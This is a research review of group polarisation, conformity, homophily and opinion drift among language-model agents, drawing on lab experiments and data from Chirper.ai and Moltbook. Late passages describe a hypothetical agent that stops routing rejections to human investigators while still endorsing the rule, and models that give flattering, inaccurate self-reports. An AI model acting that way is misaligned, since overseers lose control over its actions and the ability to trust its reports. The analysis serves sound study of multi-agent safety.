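| What the added sentence told the agent | Expected effect on polarisation | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | | | 2.5 |
| It would rather speak its mind than end up in the middle | More | +0.09 | 6.2 |
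| It agrees more easily with arguments it has not heard before | More | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| It cares about the question | More | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| The question is one of fact, not opinion | More | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| It would rather not hold the group up | Less | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last sentence, which stands for pressure to conform, had an effect that the researchers count as established, meaning that its 90% interval (about −0.43 to −0.03) excludes zero. None of the four sentences that should have increased polarisation did so reliably, but the one for unfamiliar arguments came close, with a 90% interval of about −0.02 to +0.40. More runs might show that openness to new arguments does increase polarisation.

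In the ordinary runs, the four agents took only 2.5 turns between them, and typically some never spoke. These runs therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a long exchange of arguments. The runs in which agents said what they thought are a better test because they contained two and a half times as much discussion. The agents in those runs still ended near where they had started.

### Whether copies of a model have anything new to tell one another

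A possible reason is that copies of one model, unlike the people advising Stoner's engineer, give each other few new arguments. To test this hypothesis directly, researchers would have to count the distinct arguments in the transcripts or compare groups of copies with groups that mix several models.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Shao used records of people discussing the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about several cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must work out which cards they need to turn over to check a rule such as "every vowel has an even number on its back". Most miss that they need the odd numbers as well as the vowels. For each of 100 human groups, Shao set up a group of agents, one for each person, and gave each agent its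 human counterpart's answer from before the discussion. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

In one version, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. Groups in reasoning mode still reached full agreement 91% of the time, compared with 100% when they could read the messages. These agents started from different answers, and each reached the same solution alone. But in chat mode, full agreement rose from 31% to 87% when the agents could see one another's messages. Copies of the same model therefore sometimes reason so similarly that discussion makes little difference, but not always. The puzzle is also a favourable case for the hypothesis, because it has one correct answer that a model may remember from its training. On a political question, two copies could reach the same conclusion for different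 reasons.

### Moral dilemmas

Identical agents move one another on some questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others. A lone agent considered each dilemma and rated how acceptable the harmful choice was, from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating. The agents had no personas beyond a name, so their ratings are closer to the model's own judgements than an assigned character's would be.

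Agents in groups rated the harm as more acceptable than lone agents did in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Their ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. The estimated effect in personal dilemmas was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in a group. For example, if a lone agent rated an act above 4 in 40% of cases, an agent in a group would do so in about 55%. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

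Keshmirian and colleagues also used a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: willingness to harm some people for the greater good, and equal concern for everyone, including strangers. The table shows the difference between groups and lone agents on the same logarithmic scale. A positive number means agents gave higher ratings in groups.

| Model | Acceptability of harm in the dilemmas | Willingness to harm for the greater good | Equal concern for everyone |
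|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 3.35 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | −0.43 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 1.43 | −0.23 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 1.67 | −1.15 |

The paper's text reports that equal concern rose in groups when all the models are pooled, but five of the six estimates for individual models show it falling. The safer reading is that most of these groups became more willing to use harm as a means. Human groups also become more utilitarian in such dilemmas. A recent study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to closer attention to consequences, but that does not seem to be what happened in most of the models.

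This shift is group polarisation if the lone agents already leaned towards accepting the harm. If they leaned against it and the groups objected less, the groups moved towards the middle of the scale, which is the opposite of polarisation. Averages over many dilemmas can hide a mixture of both.

Two features of the results suggest that groups shift towards accepting harm whichever way lone agents lean. All six models moved in that direction, whereas polarisation should make groups harsher about acts that lone agents condemn. People also tend to accept impersonal harm more readily than personal harm. If the models do too, polarisation should have raised approval most in the impersonal dilemmas, but approval did not rise significantly there. The results may still reflect polarisation, because the risky shift in human groups also seemed to go only one way until psychologists found questions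 on which people leaned towards caution. An equivalent test for agents would be to use only dilemmas in which lone agents firmly reject the harm, and check whether groups reject it more firmly.

The comparison also leaves open how much of the shift comes from interacting with other agents. The group agents wrote about each dilemma for six rounds before their final judgement, and a single agent that argued with itself for six rounds might have shifted too.

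### Agreeing with peers instead of outdoing them

Social comparison makes a human group more extreme only because its members want to match or outdo one another. Agents would need a similar desire for this to happen to them, and there is little sign of one. Yang's agents responded about as much to an impersonal number as to a peer's opinion. In the reconstruction of the French experiment, the sentence about not holding up the group made agents' positions less extreme.

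Agents seem to yield to one another more than people do. Shao found that 51.1% of the 45 human groups in which every member wrote something ended in unanimous agreement. The matching agent groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Limiting the comparison to these groups makes it fairer, because about a fifth of the people never posted, while agents almost always did. When all groups are included and silent members' earlier answers are counted, only 24.0% of the human groups agreed. Qwen, a second model family, also reached agreement more often than people did, but by a smaller margin.

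Groups often agreed even when they were wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle in chat mode, the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 4.7% when agents could not see one another's messages to 32% when they could, although agreement on the correct answer rose too.

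This is convergence, not group polarisation. Whether agents give way as readily on matters of opinion is less clear. Shao also used agents to replay a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring, with twenty students in five groups. The agents instead held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students had. Five groups are too few to be conclusive, but the result is relevant because group polarisation mostly concerns questions that have no correct answer.

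### Attraction to similar agents

Group identity could affect whom agents listen to and how far their views shift once they listen. Most of the evidence concerns whom they listen to.

*Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) used language model agents to repeat a 1966 American experiment on race and shared belief. A participant discussed a topic with four people, two of the participant's own race and two of another, and in each pair one agreed with the participant and one did not. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with, or to work with. A random choice would pick the two who agreed one time in six. In the original study, people chose them between 20% and 40% of the time in the campus version and about 60% of the time in the workplace version. Averaged across all versions, GPT-3.5 agents chose them 93% of the time, Qwen 2.5 agents 67% and Llama 3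 agents 66%. All three models are old by now, and homophily varied widely between the newer models in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' study.

The preference carried over to matters unrelated to politics. Borah and colleagues had agents learn about several sources of advice on a meaningless pattern-spotting task. Given a choice between a source who shared their politics but was right only half the time and one who disagreed with them but was right 80% of the time, the agents chose the like-minded source in 72% to 89% of cases. People had shown a similar preference in the experiment this one was based on.

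Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether similarity also makes an agent accept a falsehood. An agent with a persona answered a multiple-choice question, then saw the answers of two peers, given without reasons and each introduced by a one-sentence description of the peer. One description resembled the agent's own and the other did not. In the main test, both peers gave wrong answers, and the researchers looked only at cases where the agent had first answered correctly. The figures below are for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

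| Model | Accepts a similar peer's wrong answer when no other peer speaks | Accepts a dissimilar peer's wrong answer when no other peer speaks | Extra adoption of the similar peer's answer when both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 30.8% | 20.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 29.2% | 20.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 72.6% | 35.5 points |

The last column covers the pairs of peers that differed most. For the pairs that differed least, the advantage shrank to between 0 and 4.3 points. Identity mattered much more when an agent had to choose between two peers than when it heard only one. In a like-minded cluster, every peer is similar and there is no outsider to reject, so the first two columns are the better guide, and they differ by only 3 to 8 points. This kind of favouritism would do more to keep an agent from listening to outsiders than to strengthen the influence of its own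 side.

The effect also seems fairly easy to reduce. Hiding the peers' descriptions removed most of it. Lei and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt with GPT-4o, and the simplest, an instruction not to let similarity influence the evaluation of an answer, was the most effective.

### Partisan groups and matters of fact

If identity makes like-minded groups more extreme, groups of partisans should also become less accurate about facts. In a second experiment, Borah and colleagues had four agents, all Democrats or all Republicans, judge whether political news items were true. The agents gave a first judgement, tried to convince one another, received a prompt to be open to other perspectives, and judged again. Their accuracy fell. The same-party groups' final accuracy was about 60% with GPT-3.5, 41% with Llama 3 and 40% with Qwen 2.5, compared with 67%, 54% and 49% for groups with members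 from both parties.

Agents that do worse than chance on true-or-false questions are hard to interpret. The prompt told each agent only that it was a Democrat or a Republican, and some of the errors may come from the model imitating how such a person would answer. The figures for mixed groups are also final scores, so they don't show how much those groups gained from talking.

In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans for numerical answers to politically charged factual questions, then showed them estimates from others in their own party. The participants' estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together. Chuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with partisan agents in 2023. The agents also became more accurate after exchanging estimates, but they improved less when their personas had little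 detail or when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

The two results may differ because the tasks differ. Someone who sees a range of numbers can correct a wild guess without abandoning a side, whereas a dispute over whether a story is true has no middle position. Borah and colleagues also used minimal personas, which hindered the agents in the other study. Either way, a shared political identity is not enough to drive a group of agents away from the truth.

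### Copying what the group does

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether a group label affects agents' behaviour by itself by putting eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given, received and seen. It then made further choices under varied conditions. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other's. The experiment covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, in about 4,400 of these eight-agent societies.

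The label mattered a great deal when agents lost nothing by giving. When they could keep points for themselves, its median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 in the models where it had been large. The agents' experiences then mattered more, raising favouritism by a further 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. These experiences also affected how agents treated strangers with the same label.

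Chen then replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. The table shows favouritism in six of the models after three of them.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
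| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| claude-opus-5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

In the second and third histories, agents did what they had watched their group do, even when that meant favouring the other side, which a fixed loyalty to their own group would have prevented. Claude-opus-5.5 was a partial exception, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. Agents running on the stronger models also gave an individual's record more weight than group membership, giving more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a stingy member of their own group.

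Chen's figures contain something close to group polarisation in conduct, even though an agent that copies the average of what it sees can't go beyond that average. Some groups that started out favouring themselves came to do so more strongly. When agents could give without losing anything, o3 agents favoured their own group by about 4.5 points with no history and by nearly 10, the maximum, after ten rounds together. For gpt-5.6-luna, the figure rose from about 7 to 10. Favouritism also rose clearly in several other models, including gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-5.2. It changed little in some, such as gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.6-terra, and the slight favouritism of gpt-4.1-nano faded.

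Conformity can produce such a rise if agents copy the most common choice instead of the average one. If six in ten of the choices an agent has seen gave all ten points to the chooser's own group, and the rest were even splits, the average favouritism is 6 points. An agent that copies the most common choice, however, gives its own group all ten. Okawa's formula similarly turns a slight lean into near unanimity. Some of the rise could instead come from agents staying consistent with themselves. O3 agents that saw only a record of their own past favouritism still favoured their group by 5.3 points, compared with 6.9 for those that saw only other agents' choices.

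Rivalry between groups enlarges the shift in people but had no consistent effect on agents. In Chen's experiment, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group for five rounds. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points among gpt-4o agents and fell by 2.0 among gpt-5.1 agents, with no general trend across the models. In Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' experiment, group labels did more to keep agents from agreeing than to push their views further apart.

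If agents mainly copy what they have seen, how a group begins matters a lot. When gpt-6-astra agents started from scratch, they split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so they had almost no favouritism to copy. The same model favoured its own group by 5.6 points after seeing an invented history in which groups favoured themselves. For the insurer, the first few dozen notes on the board would then matter more than the name of the team that reads them.

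## Whether agents on open platforms sort themselves and drift

In most experiments with agents, the researcher assigns them to groups. Even in Piao and colleagues' simulation, where agents picked their own contacts, a prompt made them choose in every round. Agents may behave differently when thousands of people set them up for their own reasons and nobody arranges who meets whom. Two social platforms for agents come close to these conditions. On Chirper.ai, which works like X, researchers have followed agents for a year. Moltbook works like Reddit and has many more agents, but the main studies of it cover only its first days or weeks.

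### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

A person creates an agent on Chirper.ai by writing a short backstory, and the platform runs the agent without further instructions. The agent keeps a memory of its past posts and actions. At each step, a prompt lists the actions it can take next, such as posting, replying, searching for a word, reading trending posts or following another agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

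Hashemi and Macy measured homophily by comparing what the agents wrote. A small language model converted each post into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. They averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and compared agents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An algorithm then divided the network of follows into communities. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to random agents outside it. They were also 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, with similarity measured at the time of the follow.

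Agents sort themselves into loose communities without being told to. It is less clear that they sort by opinion, because embeddings mostly track subject matter. A post in favour of gun control has a similar embedding to a post against it. Some of the sorting may also happen without any preference for similar agents. An agent with a backstory about cats will probably search for cats, and it can then follow only the agents that turn up in the results.

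Political leaning is a better test of like-mindedness. Hashemi and Macy took the 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political terms and had GPT-4o mini label each as liberal, conservative, moderate or unclear. To limit the model's own slant, they ran it three times on every post, telling it to judge once as a liberal, once as a conservative and once as a moderate, and used the majority label. About 61% of the posts were not political. For the network analysis, they kept 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear lean, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative.

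| Measure | Chirper.ai agents | Network invented by a language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between camps (lower means more separate) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Ties within camps (higher means more separate) | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Assortativity (higher means more separate) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.33–0.42 |

Ties between the camps were rarer among agents than among people, but assortativity, which adjusts for each side's total number of ties, was far lower. These results can both be true if the conservative agents had few ties of any kind, because few agents would then be connected to them, whatever the others preferred. The polarisation score was about twice the human figure, but Hashemi and Macy had excluded every agent near the middle, which may have raised it. Agents also sorted themselves less than people do by whether they posted toxic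 language.

These figures don't show whether any agent's politics became more extreme, because each agent has a single score for the whole year. The study is therefore more relevant to division than to group polarisation. The liberal majority of more than five to one is consistent with the view that the underlying model sets the direction, but people wrote the backstories, and their choices could explain it just as well. The political lean of the 4,805 agents in the data that had no backstory would help to decide between these explanations.

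Hashemi and Macy also report that the agents were split over humans, with clusters of strongly positive and strongly negative scores. An agent's score is the average of its posts about humans, each counted as +1, 0 or −1. An agent that wrote only one such post and took a side therefore scores +1 or −1, so the two clusters may partly reflect agents that wrote very little about humans.

### Choosing similar company and becoming similar

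Suppose two agents write about cats and follow each other. Perhaps both already wrote about cats and one found the other, which sociologists call selection. Perhaps one started writing about cats after reading the other's posts, which is social influence. Or something else, such as a trending topic or an update to the model they run on, may have led both to write about cats. The network looks the same in all three cases. Unlike selection, which only changes who follows whom, influence changes the agents themselves, so the difference matters to an operator.

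Hashemi and Macy looked for influence in two ways, and found that agents' posts resembled their backstories less over time and that connected agents grew more alike. Similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold over a year, including among agents without a backstory. Hashemi and Macy call this evidence consistent with influence, and describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

The sixfold rise would be more convincing next to a figure for pairs of agents that never connected, because if all agents were becoming more alike, connected ones would be too. The way posts are averaged may also contribute to the rise. An average over many posts varies less than an average over a few, so if each agent's average covers everything it has posted so far, any two agents will look more alike once they have written more.

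Hashemi and Macy also trained a classifier to predict an agent's political side. Its accuracy score (F1, out of 100) was 64 using only the agent's backstory and 69 using the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours as well. The improvement doesn't show that neighbours influenced the agent's politics, because an agent that chose like-minded contacts would also be easier to predict from them.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, designed their study to separate selection from influence. They also used a year of Chirper.ai data, with about 20,000 English-language agents after filtering. They used GPT-4o mini to score the language of all an agent's posts from each week on a scale from 0 (most masculine-coded) to 100 (most feminine-coded). Individual agents' scores fluctuated a good deal. Even so, in every week of the year,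 agents' scores were closer to those of the agents they followed than they would have been in randomly rewired networks.

To measure selection, Fadaei and colleagues estimated how likely an agent was to follow someone new, given the difference between their scores. The scores were taken before the two connected, so influence between them cannot have produced the similarity. In the first eight weeks, each standard deviation of difference lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. This preference for similar agents then faded, became a weak preference for dissimilar agents in weeks 17 to 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

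For influence, they modelled the change in an agent's score from one week to the next:

$$\Delta X_{it} = \varphi X_{i,t-1} + \gamma \bar{X}_{N(i),t-1} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $X_{i,t-1}$ is agent $i$'s score in the previous week, and $\bar{X}_{N(i),t-1}$ is the average score of the agents it followed that week. $\alpha_i$ is the agent's usual level, $\tau_t$ is the effect of anything that affected all agents in week $t$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. φ measures an agent's tendency to return to its usual level. If γ is positive, agents' scores tend to rise after the agents they follow have scored high. Fadaei and colleagues estimated γ twice, the second time using instrumental variables, a method meant to remove the effect of agents having chosen to follow similar agents to begin with.

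Early in the year, both estimates were close to zero or too uncertain to support a conclusion. In weeks 33 to 48, both were positive and statistically significant, though modest. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar company and later adjusted to it, as studies of human friendships have also found. They link the fading preference for similar agents to the network becoming denser. But the platform also changed its underlying models around July 2023, in weeks 9 to 16, when the preference disappeared. The paper lists this change as a limitation, and it seems as good an explanation as density.

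Platform data can identify selection more reliably than influence. If two agents were similar before they connected, contact between them did not cause the similarity, although a shared search term might have brought them together without any preference for similar agents. The evidence for influence depends on assumptions that are harder to check. Fadaei and colleagues' model controls for anything that affected every agent in a given week, but not for something that affected only one neighbourhood, such as a topic popular among agents who already followed each other. A platform could settle whether influence occurs by showing some posts to a random half of the agents who would normally see them, but neither study had that option.

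Selection can have consequences even if no agent's views change. Fadaei and colleagues cite experiments on artificial networks, including one by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert on biased structures that arise from homophily. In these experiments, agents tended to form ties with others who shared attributes listed in their prompts, such as gender, age, race, religion or politics. If agents then pass information or work along those ties, members of a small group may receive less of both. At the insurer, agents that could choose whom to ask for a second opinion might mostly ask colleagues with a similar brief. The fraud team would then rarely hear from customer care, even though nothing prevented them from communicating.

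### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post, comment and vote while people only watch. Its topic communities are called submolts. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. According to Schlicht, the agents check the site about every half hour. In March, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and take its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The site is still running, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, around 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

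An agent's owner chooses its model, writes its instructions and can tell it what to post, but none of this appears in the public data. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied the first nine days of activity by about 27,000 agents and found that posting rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe. They take this as indirect evidence that most owners run their agents interactively. That is plausible, but an agent running on its own also stops posting when its owner shuts down the computer.

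About one agent in seven (13.7%) showed signs of coordination, such as numbered variants of the same name, duplicate posts or activity at the same times. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same text 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency token. The security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents registered in early February belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each.

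People wrote some of the posts attributed to agents on Moltbook. An unsecured database let outsiders post under agents' names, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that human users staged one of the most widely shared posts, in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language. Ning Li's study of posting times also found that people had started many of the events that made the site famous. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can give the puzzle to a language model. The famous posts were also not typical. A keyword count by Zhang and colleagues found 13,644 posts favourable to humans and 646 hostile to them.

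Owners complicate the study of drift more than impostors do. Two agents that agree may belong to the same person. An agent whose posts change may be following new instructions from its owner rather than drifting. Without seeing those instructions, nobody can distinguish this from a change that other agents caused.

### Two measurements of drift on Moltbook

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of 148,000 agents from 27 January to 28 February. They measured drift by the cosine similarity between the persona each agent declares in its profile and its posts and comments. For agents active for at least a week, the average similarity across all posts and comments to date fell from 0.509 at the end of the first day to 0.476 at the end of the seventh.

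In a second test, Feng and colleagues compared the posts each agent wrote before its most upvoted post with those it wrote after. Average similarity to the agent's persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and similarity fell for 71% of the 9,214 agents. They conclude that agents stray from their personas as they interact, and that approval from other agents makes them stray further.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared each agent with its own past instead. They took every agent with at least ten posts, divided its posts into an earlier and a later half, and averaged the embeddings in each half. Drift is then

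$$D = 1 - \cos(c_{\text{early}}, c_{\text{late}})$$

where $c_{\text{early}}$ and $c_{\text{late}}$ are the two averages. An agent whose later posts cover the same ground as its earlier ones has a $D$ near 0. Drift was generally modest, and the agents with the most posts drifted least. The agents also had no common direction. Each agent's change was nearly unrelated to the average change, and agents were as likely to move away from the centre of the forum's discussion as towards it.

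| | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The agent's declared persona | The agent's own earlier posts |
| Text | Posts and comments (posts only in the upvote test) | Posts only |
| Period | To 28 February | To 8 February |
| Result | Similarity to the persona falls over time | Modest drift, least among the most active agents |

The two findings can both hold. An agent could stop writing about its declared interests after a day or two and then write about the same new subjects for weeks, so that its posts no longer match its persona but still resemble its earlier posts. The lack of a common direction is also consistent with this, because agents with different personas can move to different subjects. The findings would conflict only if agents kept moving further from their personas the more they posted, but Feng and colleagues tracked the decline for only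 seven days.

Each measurement also has a weakness that makes its result less surprising. Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the personas of randomly chosen agents and found a median similarity of 0.491. The agents' similarity to their own personas therefore began the first week barely above chance and ended it slightly below. Only 5.8% of posts, and 11% of comments, matched the agent's own persona better than a threshold that 5% of random pairs exceeded.

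Feng and colleagues read this as weak attachment to the persona. A short self-description may also be a poor guide to what an agent will discuss. For instance, a profile describing a cheerful assistant with a dry wit fits a post on any subject. Either way, the agents' posts bore little resemblance to their profiles to begin with. The decline that did occur may reflect the end of introductions, which naturally read like profiles. Zhang and colleagues found that 47% to 67% of the content mentioned identity in the site's first two days, when agents were introducing themselves, compared with 14% from the fifth day on.

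The larger fall in similarity to the persona, after an agent's most upvoted post, may have more to do with token trading than with approval. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of all posts in their data were commands for trading a token called mbc-20, and that agents published more than 356,000 of these on 9 February alone. Such a post is little more than a line of code and doesn't resemble any agent's persona. They do not mention removing these posts before measuring drift. If the posts were left in, an agent that wrote a popular post in the first week and later started trading the token would seem to have drifted from its persona. The test also lacks a comparison with some other date. If similarity was falling anyway, the posts after any given day would match the persona less well than the posts before it.

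Li and colleagues removed posts that recurred more than 1,000 times without variation, and their data end the day before the rush. Their weakness is in the comparison between busy and quiet agents. Suppose an agent never changes, and any two of its posts have a similarity of 0.3 on average. With $n$ posts in each half, the similarity between the two halves comes out at roughly

$$\frac{0.3\,n}{1 + 0.3\,(n-1)}$$

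which gives the following amounts of apparent drift:

| Total posts by the agent | $D$ if the agent never changes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |

The most active agents would therefore look the most stable even if all agents were equally stable. Li and colleagues note that small samples may make less active agents look more variable, but they still interpret the pattern as inertia in the most active agents. A proper test could use the same number of posts from each agent.

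Two further tests by Li and colleagues do not depend on this comparison, and they come closest to measuring influence on Moltbook. In the first, they divided each agent's history into runs of ten posts and found that the next ten were no closer to the posts in that run with the most votes than to those with the fewest. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. In the second, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. Agents' later posts moved no closer to the post they had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

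This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' claim that approval drives drift. An agent could in principle move away from its persona after a success without moving towards whatever had succeeded, but then it would not be learning from the votes. This is also a reason for caution about the Chirper.ai evidence for influence. However, that platform ran older models, and its data cover a year instead of twelve days, so influence too slow to show up in the shorter period could still add up.

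Discussion on Moltbook did not form increasingly uniform clusters either. Li and colleagues measured how similar each post was to the ten most similar posts from the same day. This similarity rose for about three days after the launch and then stayed level. The average subject of all posts also settled quickly, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Communities did develop shared formats. Feng and colleagues found at least one recurring template in 130 of the 189 largest submolts, and some of the templates were for token commands. These templates are evidence of conformity in how agents write, but they are little evidence of what agents believe. Both drift measurements, like the Chirper.ai study, also provide little evidence about beliefs, because an embedding changes much more when agents change the subject than when they change their minds about the same subject.

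### Exchanges without much conversation

Human groups polarise after discussion, and there was little discussion on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of posts received no comments. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that no exchange went more than four replies deep, whereas Reddit threads often go past ten. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back in only 4.1% of cases. Almost half of the submolts (47.3%) fell silent within an hour of their creation. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also describes a sparse network with a few prominent hubs and little reciprocity, though it covers the same early days of the platform.

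Comments were also concentrated in a few accounts. In Li, Li and Zhou's study, the five busiest commenters wrote about 31% of all 1.8 million comments. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen got a response, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts.

Chirper.ai is more like a human network in that about 43% of its follows are mutual, a share similar to that among people. But following takes a single action, and two agents can follow each other without ever exchanging arguments.

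An agent can pick up new arguments, or see where others stand, by reading without replying, and neither platform's public data include what agents have read. The scarcity of conversation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with the citizens of Boulder than to doubt that agents influence each other. The test with comments helps a little, because an agent that comments on a post has presumably read it. Even then, the post can affect later writing only if the agent saves something about it, and an agent that visits every half hour amid other work may save nothing. The insurer's agents don't depend on saving what they read, because they reread the same board before every claim.

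## When a change of stated opinion is a departure from the operator's values

Most studies of agents in groups measure what the agents say. It takes an argument with four premises to conclude from them that like-minded company leads agents away from their operators' values:

1. Talking mainly to like-minded agents changes the opinions that an agent states.
2. An agent's stated opinions reveal its values.
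3. The agent's values after the change differ from those its operator intended.
4. The change lasts and affects what the agent does.

If all four are true, clustering causes value drift. If any is false, the agents may still have changed, but the change may be harmless or even welcome.

Experiments only partly support the premise about clustering, because few of them separate the effect of like-minded company from that of discussion in general. The other premises would need support even if clusters had a large effect of their own.

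### Three agents that change

An agent playing the head of a taxpayers' union may start out opposing subsidies for electric cars and no longer oppose them after twenty rounds of discussion, as happened with some claude-opus-5 agents in the experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues. The same model also played supporters of subsidies in the same panel, so the stance an agent gave up is weak evidence of the model's own values.

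Whether a change in an agent's stated opinion matters depends on what the operator uses the agent for. A polling company that uses agents to simulate voters wants each agent to stay in character but remain open to persuasion, because real voters change their minds. An operator that uses a persona only to set a friendly tone has no reason to care about the persona's opinions.

The underlying model also has a default character, the helpful assistant that its developer trained. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses models' internal activity, not their stated opinions, to measure how far they move from this character during conversations with a simulated user. The models stayed close to it while coding and writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. An agent that drops an assigned persona may be returning to this default, which its developer would probably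 not call drift.

Suppose one of the insurer's agents has been querying every repair bill from a certain garage because the bills all look alike. It stops after reading in another agent's note that the garage's software produces identical wording. The agent's opinion and conduct have changed, perhaps permanently, but this is not value drift because its priorities are the same as before. The insurer wanted honest claims paid quickly, and the agent now does this better.

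It can be hard to tell whether a good argument caused such a change. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers interrupted agents after they had read their peers' messages but before they had produced any reasoning of their own. Often, the agents' answers had already changed in the way they would after the full debate. Neutral filler text did not have this effect, and unrelated reasoning largely removed it. The reasons an agent writes down afterwards are therefore poor evidence of what changed its answer. The agents may still have responded to the arguments, since a model can take in an argument while reading it.

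Finally, suppose the insurer requires agents to pass any claim they want to reject to a human investigator. After a month on the shared board, one agent starts rejecting claims by itself. If it keeps doing so, this is value drift, even if the agent still endorses the rule whenever anyone asks. The four-premise argument does not cover this kind of drift, because it can happen without any change in stated opinion.

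Written limits make such cases easier to judge, and some come from the model's developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Anthropic says the document also covers how a model should weigh helpfulness to the company, operators and users. OpenAI has described a chain of command that includes its own rules and instructions from developers and users. An agent that refuses an operator's instruction because the model's developer forbids the requested action has therefore not drifted.

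### What stated opinions reveal

A good deal of evidence suggests that an agent's account of its own values is unreliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve model versions on nine measures of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways in different situations. The average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was close to zero (0.04). It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but was about as high (0.28) when they were asked about capable AI agents in general rather than themselves.

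The models also described themselves flatteringly, putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. Predicting one's own conduct is different from giving an opinion about car subsidies, but an operator would rely on such predictions if it checked for drift by asking its agents whether they would still follow the rules.

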